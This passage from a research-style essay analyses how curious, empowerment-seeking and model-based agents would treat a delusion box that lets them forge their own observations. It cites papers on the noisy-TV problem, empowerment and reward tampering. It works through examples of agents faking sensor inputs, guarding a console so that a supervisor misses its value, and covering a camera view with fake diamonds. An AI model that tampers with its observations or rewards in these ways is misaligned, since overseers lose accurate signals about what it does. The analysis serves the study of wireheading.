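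The knowledge gain from such tests usually becomes small fairly quickly. Suppose the box contains an electronic coin and the agent considers every bias equally likely. The first toss gives the agent 0.28 bits about the bias. After 100 tosses with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, the next toss gives about 0.007 bits. The gain never reaches zero, but the agent would learn more by investigating almost any open question about the outside world. The surprise stays near 1 bit per toss.

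Unlike Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker, a novelty seeker can gain reward from a box that contains no noise. Suppose it counts how often it has seen each observation, not how often it has visited each state, and programs the box to display 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent can predict every number, so there is no surprise or information gain, but no number repeats. At step 1,024, the number on the screen accounts for 1/1,024 of the agent's experience and gives it 10 bits of novelty. Designers could avoid this by counting visits to true states of the world, but the agent would then need a reliable way to infer those states from its observations.

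### The noisy television

Exact information gain takes a lot of computation. In *AIXIjs*, the KL agent's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Hou, An and Du (2025) note in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that practical estimates need a probability distribution over possible models of the environment, which takes substantial computing resources to maintain when observations are images. Many curious systems therefore use substitutes that need less computation, such as prediction error, and these often reward noise.

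The standard example is a television that shows static. An agent rewarded for prediction error can watch it indefinitely, since it will never learn to predict the next frame. Researchers had worried about this for some time, and *AIXIjs* mentioned a detuned television in 2016, but Hou and colleagues credit the "noisy-TV problem" to 2018 work by Yuri Burda and others. They distinguish a version in which the television is already on from one in which the agent can turn it on with a remote control.

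The remote control brings the example much closer to a delusion box. An agent near a television that is always on can only choose whether to look at it, but a remote lets the agent change what it sees wherever it is. The remote falls short of a full delusion box only because the agent can't choose the program.

One popular reward from 2018 is random network distillation (RND). A fixed neural network with random parameters turns each observation into a set of numbers, and the agent trains a second network to reproduce them. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. But every burst of television static is a new observation, and *Curiosity-Critic* reports that RND has the same problem as plain prediction error when it receives the television's pixels as input.

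*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured how strongly noise attracts an agent that cannot influence it. It compared an RND agent with an agent that learns to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television. It also covered 91% of the 371 possible states, against 36% for the other agent, but the noise had increased the number of states, so much of the RND agent's coverage came from seeing different static. Judging the agents by coverage alone would therefore repeat the RND agent's mistake of counting new static as progress. Noise reduced the success rate modestly, by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the goal-directed one.

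Rewarding the decrease in prediction error is more promising, since errors on static don't decrease with practice, but the decrease is hard to measure properly. *Curiosity-Critic* tested a version from one of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers that measures progress from a single sample, which in noisy places can look like progress by chance. With this reward, the world model's average error took 34,400 steps to drop below 3.0, over 21,000 more than with the learned critic that *Curiosity-Critic* proposes. Its final error of 2.94 was worse on average than that of random exploration. Schmidhuber's other 1991 reward, raw prediction error, failed completely.

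Hou and colleagues deal with the problem by training two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other learns how large an error the previous version of the first network would be expected to make in a given situation. The reward is

reward = expected log error before the last update − log error now

If the log error on static averages 3 both before and after an update, the reward averages zero, whereas a fall from 3 to 1 on an opening door gives a reward of 2. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero and otherwise at least proportional to it. This is a lower bound, so the reward could still be too large for the information gained. The proof also assumes normally distributed noise, and they acknowledge that the method's robustness is hard to analyse without this assumption.

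Their experiments include versions of the remote control. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the "idle" action replaced the true observation with a random photograph. The agent rewarded for learning progress visited 1,340 places, more than any other agent. It also scored highest, at 1,434, when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels. A method that rewards novelty did slightly better in the maze without noise.

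Another experiment comes even closer to a noisy delusion box. The agent drives a car in a valley and has an additional control. Setting the control above zero freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached, with and without this control:

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise | Drop |
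|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND error | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The last method in the table probably failed so badly because it ignores only what the agent's actions don't affect, and here the agent's own action produces the noise. It should do better against a television that is always on. Learning progress had the smallest drop, but its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress was nearly 15 percentage points. Learning progress also explored less than several other methods when there was no noise.

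### Puzzles of the agent's own making

Rewarding learning progress protects an agent against noise because noise can't be learned. But an agent with a delusion box could choose a program whose output it can learn. The ideal agent would gain nothing from this, since it knows everything the program will do as soon as the program is written. A real agent has limited computing power, so it may be able to learn a great deal from its own program.

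*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference. In classical information theory, a deterministic process cannot add information to its input. Yet mathematicians learn new things from axioms they already have, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman play from only the rules and games against itself. The paper resolves this paradox by taking into account the observer's limited computing power. It separates what such an observer cannot predict, called time-bounded entropy, from the structure it can learn, called epiplexity. The paper is about the value of training data, not curious agents, but its distinction corresponds closely to that between surprise and information gain.

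A delusion box doesn't need real noise to keep surprising an agent that is rewarded for surprise and has limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence. If the generator is good, no observer with realistic computing power can tell its output from true randomness without the seed. The agent chose the seed, but its predictive model may not have access to it. Hou and colleagues' network, for example, predicts the next observation from only the current observation and action, so it would have no record of a seed entered a hundred steps earlier. The agent could therefore find its own pseudorandom program surprising forever.

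An agent rewarded for learning progress would soon lose interest in that program, because it could not improve its predictions. It could get more reward from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Finzi and colleagues use the game as an example of structure that only a limited observer needs to learn. An observer with unlimited computing power can calculate every future state of the grid, but a limited one has to discover that certain patterns persist, move and interact in regular ways. Its predictions improve as it discovers them. When the improvement slows, the agent can load another program.

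Suppose each new program takes 50 steps to learn and earns the agent 10 units of reward. The box is then worth 0.2 units a step as long as the agent can find suitable programs, and the outside world is worth more only if the agent can learn from it faster. The box has the advantage that the agent can choose puzzles of the right difficulty and doesn't have to travel between them. Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, which an agent earns by finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed, should create the same incentive. *AIXIjs* calls the Shannon agent closely related to Schmidhuber's curious learner because both measure utility in bits, but the Shannon agent would use a box to get data it cannot compress, while Schmidhuber's learner would need data it can learn to compress better.

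It is debatable whether an agent that sets itself puzzles is deceiving itself. It ends up with more knowledge and no false beliefs, unlike an agent that forgets things to relearn them or one that forces itself into false certainty. It might even learn something useful, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, although Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure relevance to any particular task. But if the designers rewarded learning progress to get the agent to learn about its surroundings, the agent is collecting the reward without learning about them.

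We cannot judge from Hou and colleagues' experiments how likely this is, because all their displays show noise that no agent could learn to predict. A better test would give the agent a remote control for a television with hundreds of channels, each showing a different learnable sequence, and measure how often the agent leaves the television to explore the maze.

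## Empowerment: control of the sensors or control of the world

An agent that maximises its empowerment would ignore a television that shows only static, because nothing it does changes the static. It would value a television with 256 channels and a working remote control at 8 bits (log₂ 256), even if it had already seen everything on every channel. A delusion box would attract a surprise seeker if it produced noise, an agent rewarded for learning progress if it produced puzzles, and an empowerment seeker if the agent could choose the box's output.

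### Options counted in bits

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a utility function that would suit any animal or robot. They thought evolution's feedback through death was hardly enough to explain how animals adapt, and wanted something an individual could evaluate from moment to moment. Money, rank among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) all seemed useful because they leave more options. A 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, sums up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

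Empowerment is the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows. The agent picks the whole sequence in advance and reads its sensor only at the end. Empowerment depends on the starting state, so the agent can use it to rank states.

In a discrete world without noise, the agent's actions determine its sensor reading, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can reach in n steps.

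On an endless grid, an agent that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.93 bits for five steps (61 cells). Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. If the agent's sensor also reported the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because a final cell now counted once for each place the box could end up. If the sensor did not report the box's position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

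Later variants change what counts as an action or an outcome. In his 2011 thesis, Philippe Capdepuy lets the agent react to what it sees along the way. As Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, this requires replacing mutual information with directed information, which counts the influence of actions on later observations but not the influence of observations on later actions. They also extend the measure to any stretch of the agent's life. Klyubin and colleagues had already suggested that the outcome could be a series of sensor readings or include the agent's memory.

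### The agent that built stairs

Empowerment can lead an agent to gain real control. Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. It could walk in four directions, climb one block at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. At each turn, it estimated the 15-step empowerment of the state that each of its 12 possible actions would lead to, and took the action with the highest estimate. Since there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, for each estimate it tried 10,000 at random and counted the different locations where they ended.

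After about 100 steps, the agent had built a rough staircase to the upper part of its world. An agent that acted at random left the blocks almost as they were.

Salge and colleagues later compared three agents with the same objective but different bodies in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth in the lowest five layers. The climbing agent usually dug down first and then built stairs with the blocks it removed. Its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700. The flying agent cleared the blocks out of the middle because they only got in its way. The agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was.

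In another test, a stream of lava divided the world in two. The climbing agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. It also avoided touching the lava, although dying carried no explicit penalty. A dead agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero.

Building the staircase improved the agent's environment as well as its position. Salge and Polani point out that if someone replaced the agent with a similar one, the new agent would benefit from the stairs too.

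But none of the 12 actions could change the agent's location reading except by moving the agent or the blocks around it. The agent also had an exact model of its world, so it couldn't overestimate its control by misunderstanding how blocks behave. These experiments therefore show how an empowerment-driven agent behaves when it can't tamper with its observations. If the 3 × 3 × 8 world had contained a console that could write any of its 72 locations into the location sensor, access to the console would have given the agent log₂ 72, or 6.17, bits of empowerment, at least as much as any staircase could.

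### The capacity of a delusion box

Ring and Orseau did not include an empowerment seeker among their agents, but we can derive how it would value the delusion box from their setting and the definition of empowerment. In their setting, an action consists of a program d for the box and an ordinary action aᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). We count both components as the agent's action and take o as the outcome. If |O| is the number of possible observations, then

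I(d, aᵉ ; o) = H(o) − H(o | d, aᵉ) ≤ H(o) ≤ log₂ |O|

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because a variable with |O| possible values has the most entropy when all of them are equally likely. So no agent, with or without a delusion box, can have more than log₂ |O| bits of one-step empowerment.

An agent with the box reaches this limit. For every observation x, there is a program that outputs x whatever it receives. Suppose the agent picks one of these |O| programs at random, with equal probabilities. Every observation is then equally likely, so H(o) = log₂ |O|. Once we know the program, we know the observation, so H(o | d, aᵉ) = 0. Therefore

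empowerment with the box = log₂ |O|

If the agent's sensor is an 8-bit display, which can show 256 pictures, the agent gets 8 bits of empowerment from the delusion box, compared with 2.32 bits from choosing which of five cells to walk to.

The box also removes noise. Suppose a lever is meant to switch a light on or off, but one time in ten the light ends up in the wrong state. This lever gives the agent 0.53 bits of empowerment. It would give 0.76 bits if it failed only when the agent tried to turn the light on, and 0.9 bits if the agent could see each time that the lever had jammed. A one-bit display that always shows what the agent selects gives 1 bit, so the agent prefers controlling a picture of the light to controlling the real light with an unreliable lever.

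The box has the largest advantage when the sensors can register much more than the agent could bring about without it. On the grid, the agent can reach 265 cells in 11 steps, which is more than the 256 readings of an 8-bit position sensor. If 256 of these cells each produce a different reading, the box adds nothing at that horizon. But most cameras have a far higher limit. A camera with only 1,000 black-or-white pixels could register 1,000 bits, while walking 1,000 steps on the grid gives about 21 bits.

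An agent also needs enough actions to choose among the pictures, because its empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences. With 12 actions and 15 steps, this limit is about 54 bits. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't have this problem because a single action can contain a whole program. A real robot might have to enter its program one button press at a time, so a short planning horizon would make the box look less valuable.

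An agent that estimates empowerment from random samples could overlook the box, even if an exact calculation would rate it above everything else. If the block-world agent had to enter an exact code of five actions to open a console, only about one random 15-step sequence in 23,000 would contain the code. Salge and colleagues found that their method underestimates empowerment when outcomes are hard to discover, so an agent that uses it might make this mistake.

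### Having the box and using it

A reward seeker has to use a delusion box to gain anything from it, but an empowerment seeker gets the full value just from being able to use it, because empowerment depends on what the agent's actions would do if it took them. Salge and colleagues tested an agent that could not climb out of a hole once it had dug one, so it never dug and stayed on the surface, where it could reach nine locations. Its empowerment estimate also included locations underground, because it could have dug down to them at any time.

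The same would be true of the delusion box. Suppose the agent has 8 bits of empowerment within reach of a console that programs its display, and 2.32 bits everywhere else. It goes to the console. Showing itself a forged picture would not raise its score any further, so it may leave the display alone and see the world as it is. But it has a strong reason to guard the console. If an errand carries a 10% risk that someone will remove the console, the agent's expected score afterwards falls by 0.1 × (8 − 2.32), or 0.57 bits. A supervisor who checked the camera feed for forgeries might find none and wrongly conclude that the console doesn't matter to the agent.

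An empowerment seeker can keep observing the world while retaining the ability to replace its observations. It therefore avoids the dilemma of Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, which has to replace its observations to satisfy its goal and then can't see threats coming.

Salge and colleagues mention a proposed measure, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started. This would stop the agent that can't climb from counting the bottom of a hole, but it wouldn't exclude the delusion box, since the agent can undo any program by choosing another.

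An agent must find a box before it can guard it, and an agent rewarded only for empowerment explores poorly. In the grid world of Mantiuk and colleagues, an agent that maximised one-step empowerment over predefined states never left its starting state. A second agent, which learned its own representation of the world, explored its first room but never got past the narrow exit. Neither agent would have found a console in the next room. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the environment. The reward for information gain could lead such an agent to a box, and the reward for empowerment could then lead it to keep the box.

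#### A version that rewards use

Abel and colleagues also define empowerment for a single agent as how much its actual behavior influences its observations. Under this definition, an unused box adds no empowerment, and neither does a box that always shows the same picture. To score 8 bits per step, the agent would have to choose a new picture at random each time.

The agent would then stop learning from what it sees. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. They prove that the sum of empowerment and plasticity over the same interval cannot exceed a limit set by the interval's length and the number of possible actions and observations, so an agent whose empowerment reaches that limit has no plasticity.

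They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a random process switches the light. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room, until in the last one the mouse controls the light completely. The mouse can learn most about the random process in the first room and nothing about it in the last. An agent that fills its display with pictures it chooses is like the mouse in the last room. The theorem concerns influence that the agent actually exerts, so an agent that has the box but doesn't use it can keep learning.

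### When the box is always available

The console was in one place, so the agent still had a reason to open doors and remove obstacles to get to it. Ring and Orseau's box is available everywhere, because every action includes a program for it. The derivation therefore applies to every state, and every state scores log₂ |O|. A locked cell with no room to move normally has an empowerment of log₂ 1, or 0 bits. With an 8-bit box, it has 8 bits, the same as open country.

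An agent that breaks ties at random, as Salge and colleagues' agent does, would then act at random and build a staircase only by accident. So the box removes the agent's reason to seek real control even if the agent never programs the box.

Klyubin and colleagues found a harmless form of this effect in their first experiments. They gave an agent a sensor with 16 readings for the direction of a signal source, and evolved sets of movements that maximised its four-step empowerment. Near the source, the agent reached the sensor's limit of 4 bits. Farther away, it could not travel far enough to change the direction much, and scored 2.81 bits. When they allowed longer jumps, all six starting places scored 4 bits, so empowerment no longer distinguished between them. The agent really could get around the source from every starting place, whereas a delusion box makes the scores just as uniform even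 though the agent may be unable to move.

An agent with an ever-present box would have only one preference left, which is to stay able to act and keep the box working. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. The agent with the box would therefore score log₂ |O| while both conditions held, and 0 afterwards. Apart from the scale, this resembles the utility of Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which gets 1 if its code is intact and 0 otherwise.

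But the two agents would protect different things. The original definition of empowerment considers every action the body could take, whatever program is choosing. If the environment replaced the agent's code with Ring and Orseau's "simpleton", which always takes the same action, the body and the box would keep the same capacity. The agent would have a reason to prevent this only if the simpleton was likely to get the body destroyed or lose the box. Under Abel and colleagues' definition for a single agent, the simpleton has no empowerment, because an action that never varies carries no information, so an agent maximizing that quantity does have a reason to protect its code.

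### Counting states of the world

We can remove the box's advantage by measuring the agent's influence on the world instead of on its sensors. Salge and colleagues note that some early work on empowerment already did this by treating the agent's sensor as if it showed the entire state of the world.

Let W be the state of the inner environment after the agent has acted. The information that the two parts of the action carry about W is

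I(d, aᵉ ; W) = I(aᵉ ; W) + I(d ; W | aᵉ)

The last term is the information the program adds about the inner environment once the ordinary actions are known. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so this term is zero and the maximum is the same as without a box. This derivation covers action sequences that the agent fixes in advance, but it should extend to agents that react to what they see, for the same reason as with information gain.

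These are the derived scores, in bits, for the examples above:

| Situation | Sensor readings, no box | Sensor readings, 8-bit box always available | States of the inner environment, same box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked cell | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Lever that fails one time in ten | 0.53 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Open grid, one step | 2.32 | 8 | 2.32 |
| Open grid, five steps | 5.93 | 8 | 5.93 |

If the agent counts states of the inner environment, it again has a reason to leave the locked cell, repair the lever or build stairs.

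An agent rewarded for control of the world may also have a reason not to blind itself. Suppose a robot stands at a door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. If the robot can see which, its empowerment is 1 bit when the door is unlocked (it can go out or stay in) and 0 when it is locked, an average of 0.5 bits. If it has covered its view of the door with a fake picture, it can only try the handle without knowing whether the door will open, and its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. Salge and colleagues state that, in general, information about the starting state can only increase empowerment. Under the sensor version, by contrast, an agent with a delusion box loses no empowerment by not knowing where it is, because the programs that output a fixed picture work equally well everywhere.

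However, the agent doesn't observe W, so it has to infer the present state of the world from its observations and use a model to predict what each action would do. Its score is now an estimate, which a wrong model can inflate just as the box inflated the sensor reading.

The designers also have to decide which states of the world to count. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent whose actions can change how its reward sensor works, and treats the function that distorts the reward as part of the state of the world. This is reasonable, because a rewired sensor is a physical fact. But if we measured empowerment over such states, every setting of the delusion box would be a different outcome. A box with 1,024 settings would give the agent at least 10 bits of empowerment, even if its display could show only 256 pictures. Measuring empowerment over world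 states therefore removes the incentive to use the box only if the box's settings are left out of those states.

### Who draws the boundary

Abel and colleagues define empowerment relative to an interface, which consists of fixed sets of possible actions and observations. The mathematics does not determine where in a machine this interface lies. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries with their environment, and that key quantities can change with the choice of boundary.

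A robot on the open grid has a camera that sends pictures through a cable to its processor, and a delusion box is attached to the cable. With the same hardware, the robot's empowerment depends on where we draw the agent's boundary and what we count as the outcome. If we draw the boundary at the lens, the box is inside the agent, and the robot's one-step empowerment is the 2.32 bits it gets from moving. If we draw it where the cable meets the processor, the box is part of the environment and the robot has 8 bits. If we include memory in the outcome, as Klyubin and colleagues suggest, and the robot can write to 1,000 bits of its own memory, it has at least 1,000 bits of empowerment, given enough time to write them.

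The software that calculates the reward can use only the data that reaches it, wherever the designers choose to put the boundary. If they define the lens as the sensor, the software still has to infer what the lens received from what came out of the cable. This is the same estimation problem as before, except that the software has to estimate the input to the lens instead of the state of the world.

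Another option is to exclude the box's programs from the actions the agent maximises over. The robot's score would then be 2.32 bits, even though it could still use the box. This exclusion is easy in Ring and Orseau's notation, where the program is a separate component of each action. But a robot that rewires its camera by hand uses the same motors it uses to open a door, so no list of forbidden motor commands would separate the two.

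Designers can also restrict which outcomes count. Salge and colleagues, for example, counted only the agent's location and not the arrangement of the blocks. They note that using only location sensors makes the agent care about its potential influence on its own location. Forged pictures then no longer count, although a forged location signal still would.

Replacing the agent, as in the staircase example, gives a rough test of whether a change was made to the world or to the agent. A second robot could use stairs that the first one built, but it would gain nothing if the first had rewired its own camera. The test fails if the delusion box is a console that can write to any robot's display, since the second robot could use the console too.

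#### Universal agents and variational empowerment

The choice of outcomes also affects an attempt to bring empowerment into the theory of AIXI. Exact channel capacity is usually too hard to compute in large worlds, so practical systems often use variational empowerment. They train a decoder q that looks at an outcome and estimates the probability of each action sequence z that might have produced it. The score is

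variational empowerment = average of log [ q(z | outcome) / p(z) ]

where p(z) is the probability of the sequence before anyone sees the outcome. For a given way of choosing actions, the score never exceeds the mutual information between actions and outcomes, and it equals the mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are right.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, apply this idea to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their form of Self-AIXI penalizes divergence between the agent's current policy and the optimal one. They interpret this penalty as the gap between variational and exact empowerment, and show that the gap closes as the agent learns. They conclude that a universal agent may seek power for its own sake, not only because power helps it obtain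 rewards. If they are right, a reward seeker would have reason to value a delusion box both for the rewards it could forge and for the control it would gain over its observations.

The argument is purely theoretical, and it has a weakness. Closing the gap makes the variational score an accurate estimate of the agent's control, but doesn't by itself move the agent to states where it has more control.

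Their choice of outcomes is also a problem. They use histories, which they define as containing the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. If we take this literally, the outcome always reveals exactly what the agent did, and the maximum mutual information is the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences. An agent with 12 actions and 15 steps would have about 54 bits of empowerment in every state, even in the locked cell and without a delusion box. If we remove the actions, only observations and rewards remain, and the box can forge both.

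## Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to make inference part of the utility function. The agent infers the state of the world from everything it has seen and done, and then scores that state. He had ordinary goals in mind, such as keeping a person healthy, and not all of the intrinsic rewards fit his method.

### Observations, actions and histories

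A utility function is observation-based if it depends only on the observations in a history:

u(h) = g(o₁, …, oₜ)

Suppose two histories contain the same thermometer readings, all 21. In one the room is warm, and in the other the agent has programmed its delusion box to output 21. A utility function computed only from observations must give both histories the same score, because they differ only in the agent's actions. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker and goal seeker both use utility functions of this kind.

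The similar term "observation-utility maximization" means something different. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, uses it for what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call optimising a history-based reward function. A fixed function scores the agent's whole history, including its actions. Such an agent has no reward signal to overwrite, and it has no reason to edit its utility function as long as it judges every plan by its current one. But it may still have a reason to fake the function's inputs. For example, if the function gives a point for each picture of a parcel on a doorstep, the agent can earn the point with a forged picture.

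The LessWrong post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* objects more broadly that a function of the whole history still takes in only what the agent can see, not what is going on outside it. This is true, but it also applies to a learned model, since, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent's beliefs cannot contain more information than the history they summarise. Including the actions lets the function give the programmed 21 and the honest 21 different scores, though someone still has to write a function that does so.

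### From a history to a utility

Hibbard does this in two steps. First, the agent finds the most probable model of its environment:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so shorter programs have higher priors. Suppose a sensor has shown 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128, while a program that simulates a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the fair-coin program is three bits shorter, its prior is eight times as high, so it has the higher product P(h | q)ρ(q). After 100 observations that include 80 ones, the first program gives the history a probability about 230 million times as high as the fair-coin program does, which far outweighs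 the difference in priors.

Second, the agent averages utility over the hidden states that the model implies. A model of a house might include the temperature of a room that has no thermometer. If z is a possible history of such hidden states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where q is now the model from the first step. One of Hibbard's examples of a utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If the agent's model gives a probability of 0.7 that Smith is healthy, its utility is 0.7. Forging a picture of a healthy Smith won't help, because the model includes the box and the agent's own use of it. The picture is therefore no evidence about Smith, and the probability stays at 0.7.

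The designers cannot write u_q in advance, since they don't know what model the agent will learn. Instead they write a specification, such as Smith's name, address and photographs, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches. Until it has a good model, it follows a separate training utility function that rewards learning. In his later book, Hibbard says this could be the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker, −ρ(h), which would make curiosity a preparation for the real goal. But −ρ(h) rewards noise as well as knowledge, so in a world with a rich source of noise, the agent might spend its training watching the noise and never learn the model it needs.

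### Two worlds with a delusion box

Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and otherwise 0. With probability 0.01 the result comes out the wrong way round.
- r takes the old value of s.
- v takes the old value of r.

The agent sees s and v, but not r. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what both observations show. Its utility is 1 when another of its actions, a, equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

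Before the agent can match this variable, it has to discover that the variable exists. When the agent isn't using the box, the two visible values usually run through a seven-step cycle. Two binary values have only four combinations, so they cannot distinguish all seven steps, and there must be at least one more variable. If the agent uses the box to fake its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so it must have continued behind the box. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules (with the two inputs to s in either order) reproduced the cycle. A coincidence in the data could still mislead the agent, but this becomes very unlikely with enough training.

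Once the agent has this model, its utility for choosing a = 1 is the probability it assigns to r = 1, and likewise for 0. If it is 90% sure of the value of r, it can get a utility of 0.9 by choosing that value. If it considers both values equally likely, its utility is 0.5 for either choice.

Hibbard's book puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it keeps looking and 0.5 if it keeps the box on. His equations imply slightly higher accuracy for looking. Since r is the previous value of s, an agent that looked at the last step knows r for certain, and its accuracy falls to 0.99 after one missed look. As errors accumulate, the equations give an accuracy of 0.96 after seven missed looks and 0.72 after 70, approaching 0.5 in the long run. Each use of the box therefore reduces the agent's utility, and Hibbard concludes that it will leave the box off.

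In his second example, the agent can see the variable that matters, s, but has to predict it. s keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. The agent's utility is 1 if its last guess equals the current value of s. An agent that observes s is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 in the long run. With the delusion box permanently on, it can only guess and averages 0.5.

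Suppose we change one thing and compare the guess with the agent's observation instead of with s. The agent can now guess 1 and have the box display 1, and it is right every time:

| What the guess has to match | Average utility when looking | Average utility with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that computes utility from a model of the world has two reasons to avoid the delusion box. A forged observation cannot raise its utility, because the agent knows the observation is forged. The forgery also hides information the agent needs to choose well. Hibbard relies mainly on the second reason, arguing that the agent must estimate hidden variables accurately to maximise utility, so it has to keep observing.

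Both reasons depend on the utility function taking the agent's actions into account. If it ignored them, the agent could not account for having blinded itself.

Hibbard arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. Their happiness mattered to him, but he couldn't see them, so he judged it from a mental model in which they were resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't change such a model, because he knows that films are make-believe.

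### What the examples leave open

Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this by example and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. In both examples the agent's actions have no effect on the hidden variables, which keeps the mathematics simple but leaves out most of what an agent normally does. No known algorithm always finds the most probable program, so a real agent would have to use an approximation. Its model could then contain errors, which would carry over into its utility. In his book, Hibbard replies that such errors can cause worse problems than wireheading, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair.

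The specification might also match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. The agent then either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to avoid this. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot write a model-based utility function, but he adds that they would have the same difficulty with a utility function based on observations.

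Another limit is that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world can calculate everything that will happen, so it has no need to look. Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so agents can never predict it perfectly. But some randomness in the world doesn't make every observation valuable. In his second example, the agent needs to look only at the step when s changes. It could leave the box on for the other three steps and still average 0.875, so it has no reason to use or avoid the box during those steps. A model-based utility function makes an agent value the information it needs for its goal, which may be much less than all the information available.

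### Would the agent change its utility function?

An agent that avoids the box because of its utility function might still replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard's Proposition 4 rules this out under three assumptions:

- The agent discounts future utility by the same factor at every step.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its program only if this strictly increases its expected utility.

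Under these assumptions, the agent always has a best action that leaves its program unchanged. Suppose that switching to another program were strictly better. Then at some later point the new program would have to make a better choice than the old one. But the agent judges both choices by its present utility function, and its present program already picks the best choice by that function, so no such point can exist.

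The second assumption excludes the mortal agents that Ring and Orseau studied, whose code the environment can overwrite. Hibbard also notes that the proposition applies to reward seekers as well as to agents with model-based utility. A reward seeker would therefore keep its utility function and go on using the box.

An agent should sometimes change its utility function. Hibbard points out that a utility function computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers intended, so the agent should recompute it as the model improves. But the agent may do better by its current approximation if it removes these updates. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) discusses one version of this problem, in which an agent that is still learning its values has a reason to influence what it learns. He also presents an agent that avoids the problem by being "indifferent".

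### Pictures taped to the lens

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study agents that receive rewards from a separate piece of software, the reward function. They distinguish tampering with the function's code from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the inputs if it changes the relationship between its observations and the features that matter for the task beyond the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what it sees, but stays within that range. A self-driving car tampers with its inputs if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

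The definition refers to task features because a camera may work perfectly while the agent cheats. If a robot holds a photograph in front of the camera's lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the relationship between the picture and the parcel has changed.

Their example is a grid in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds around. It sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of a goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, like photographs taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The grid contains one real diamond, but the agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares in its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

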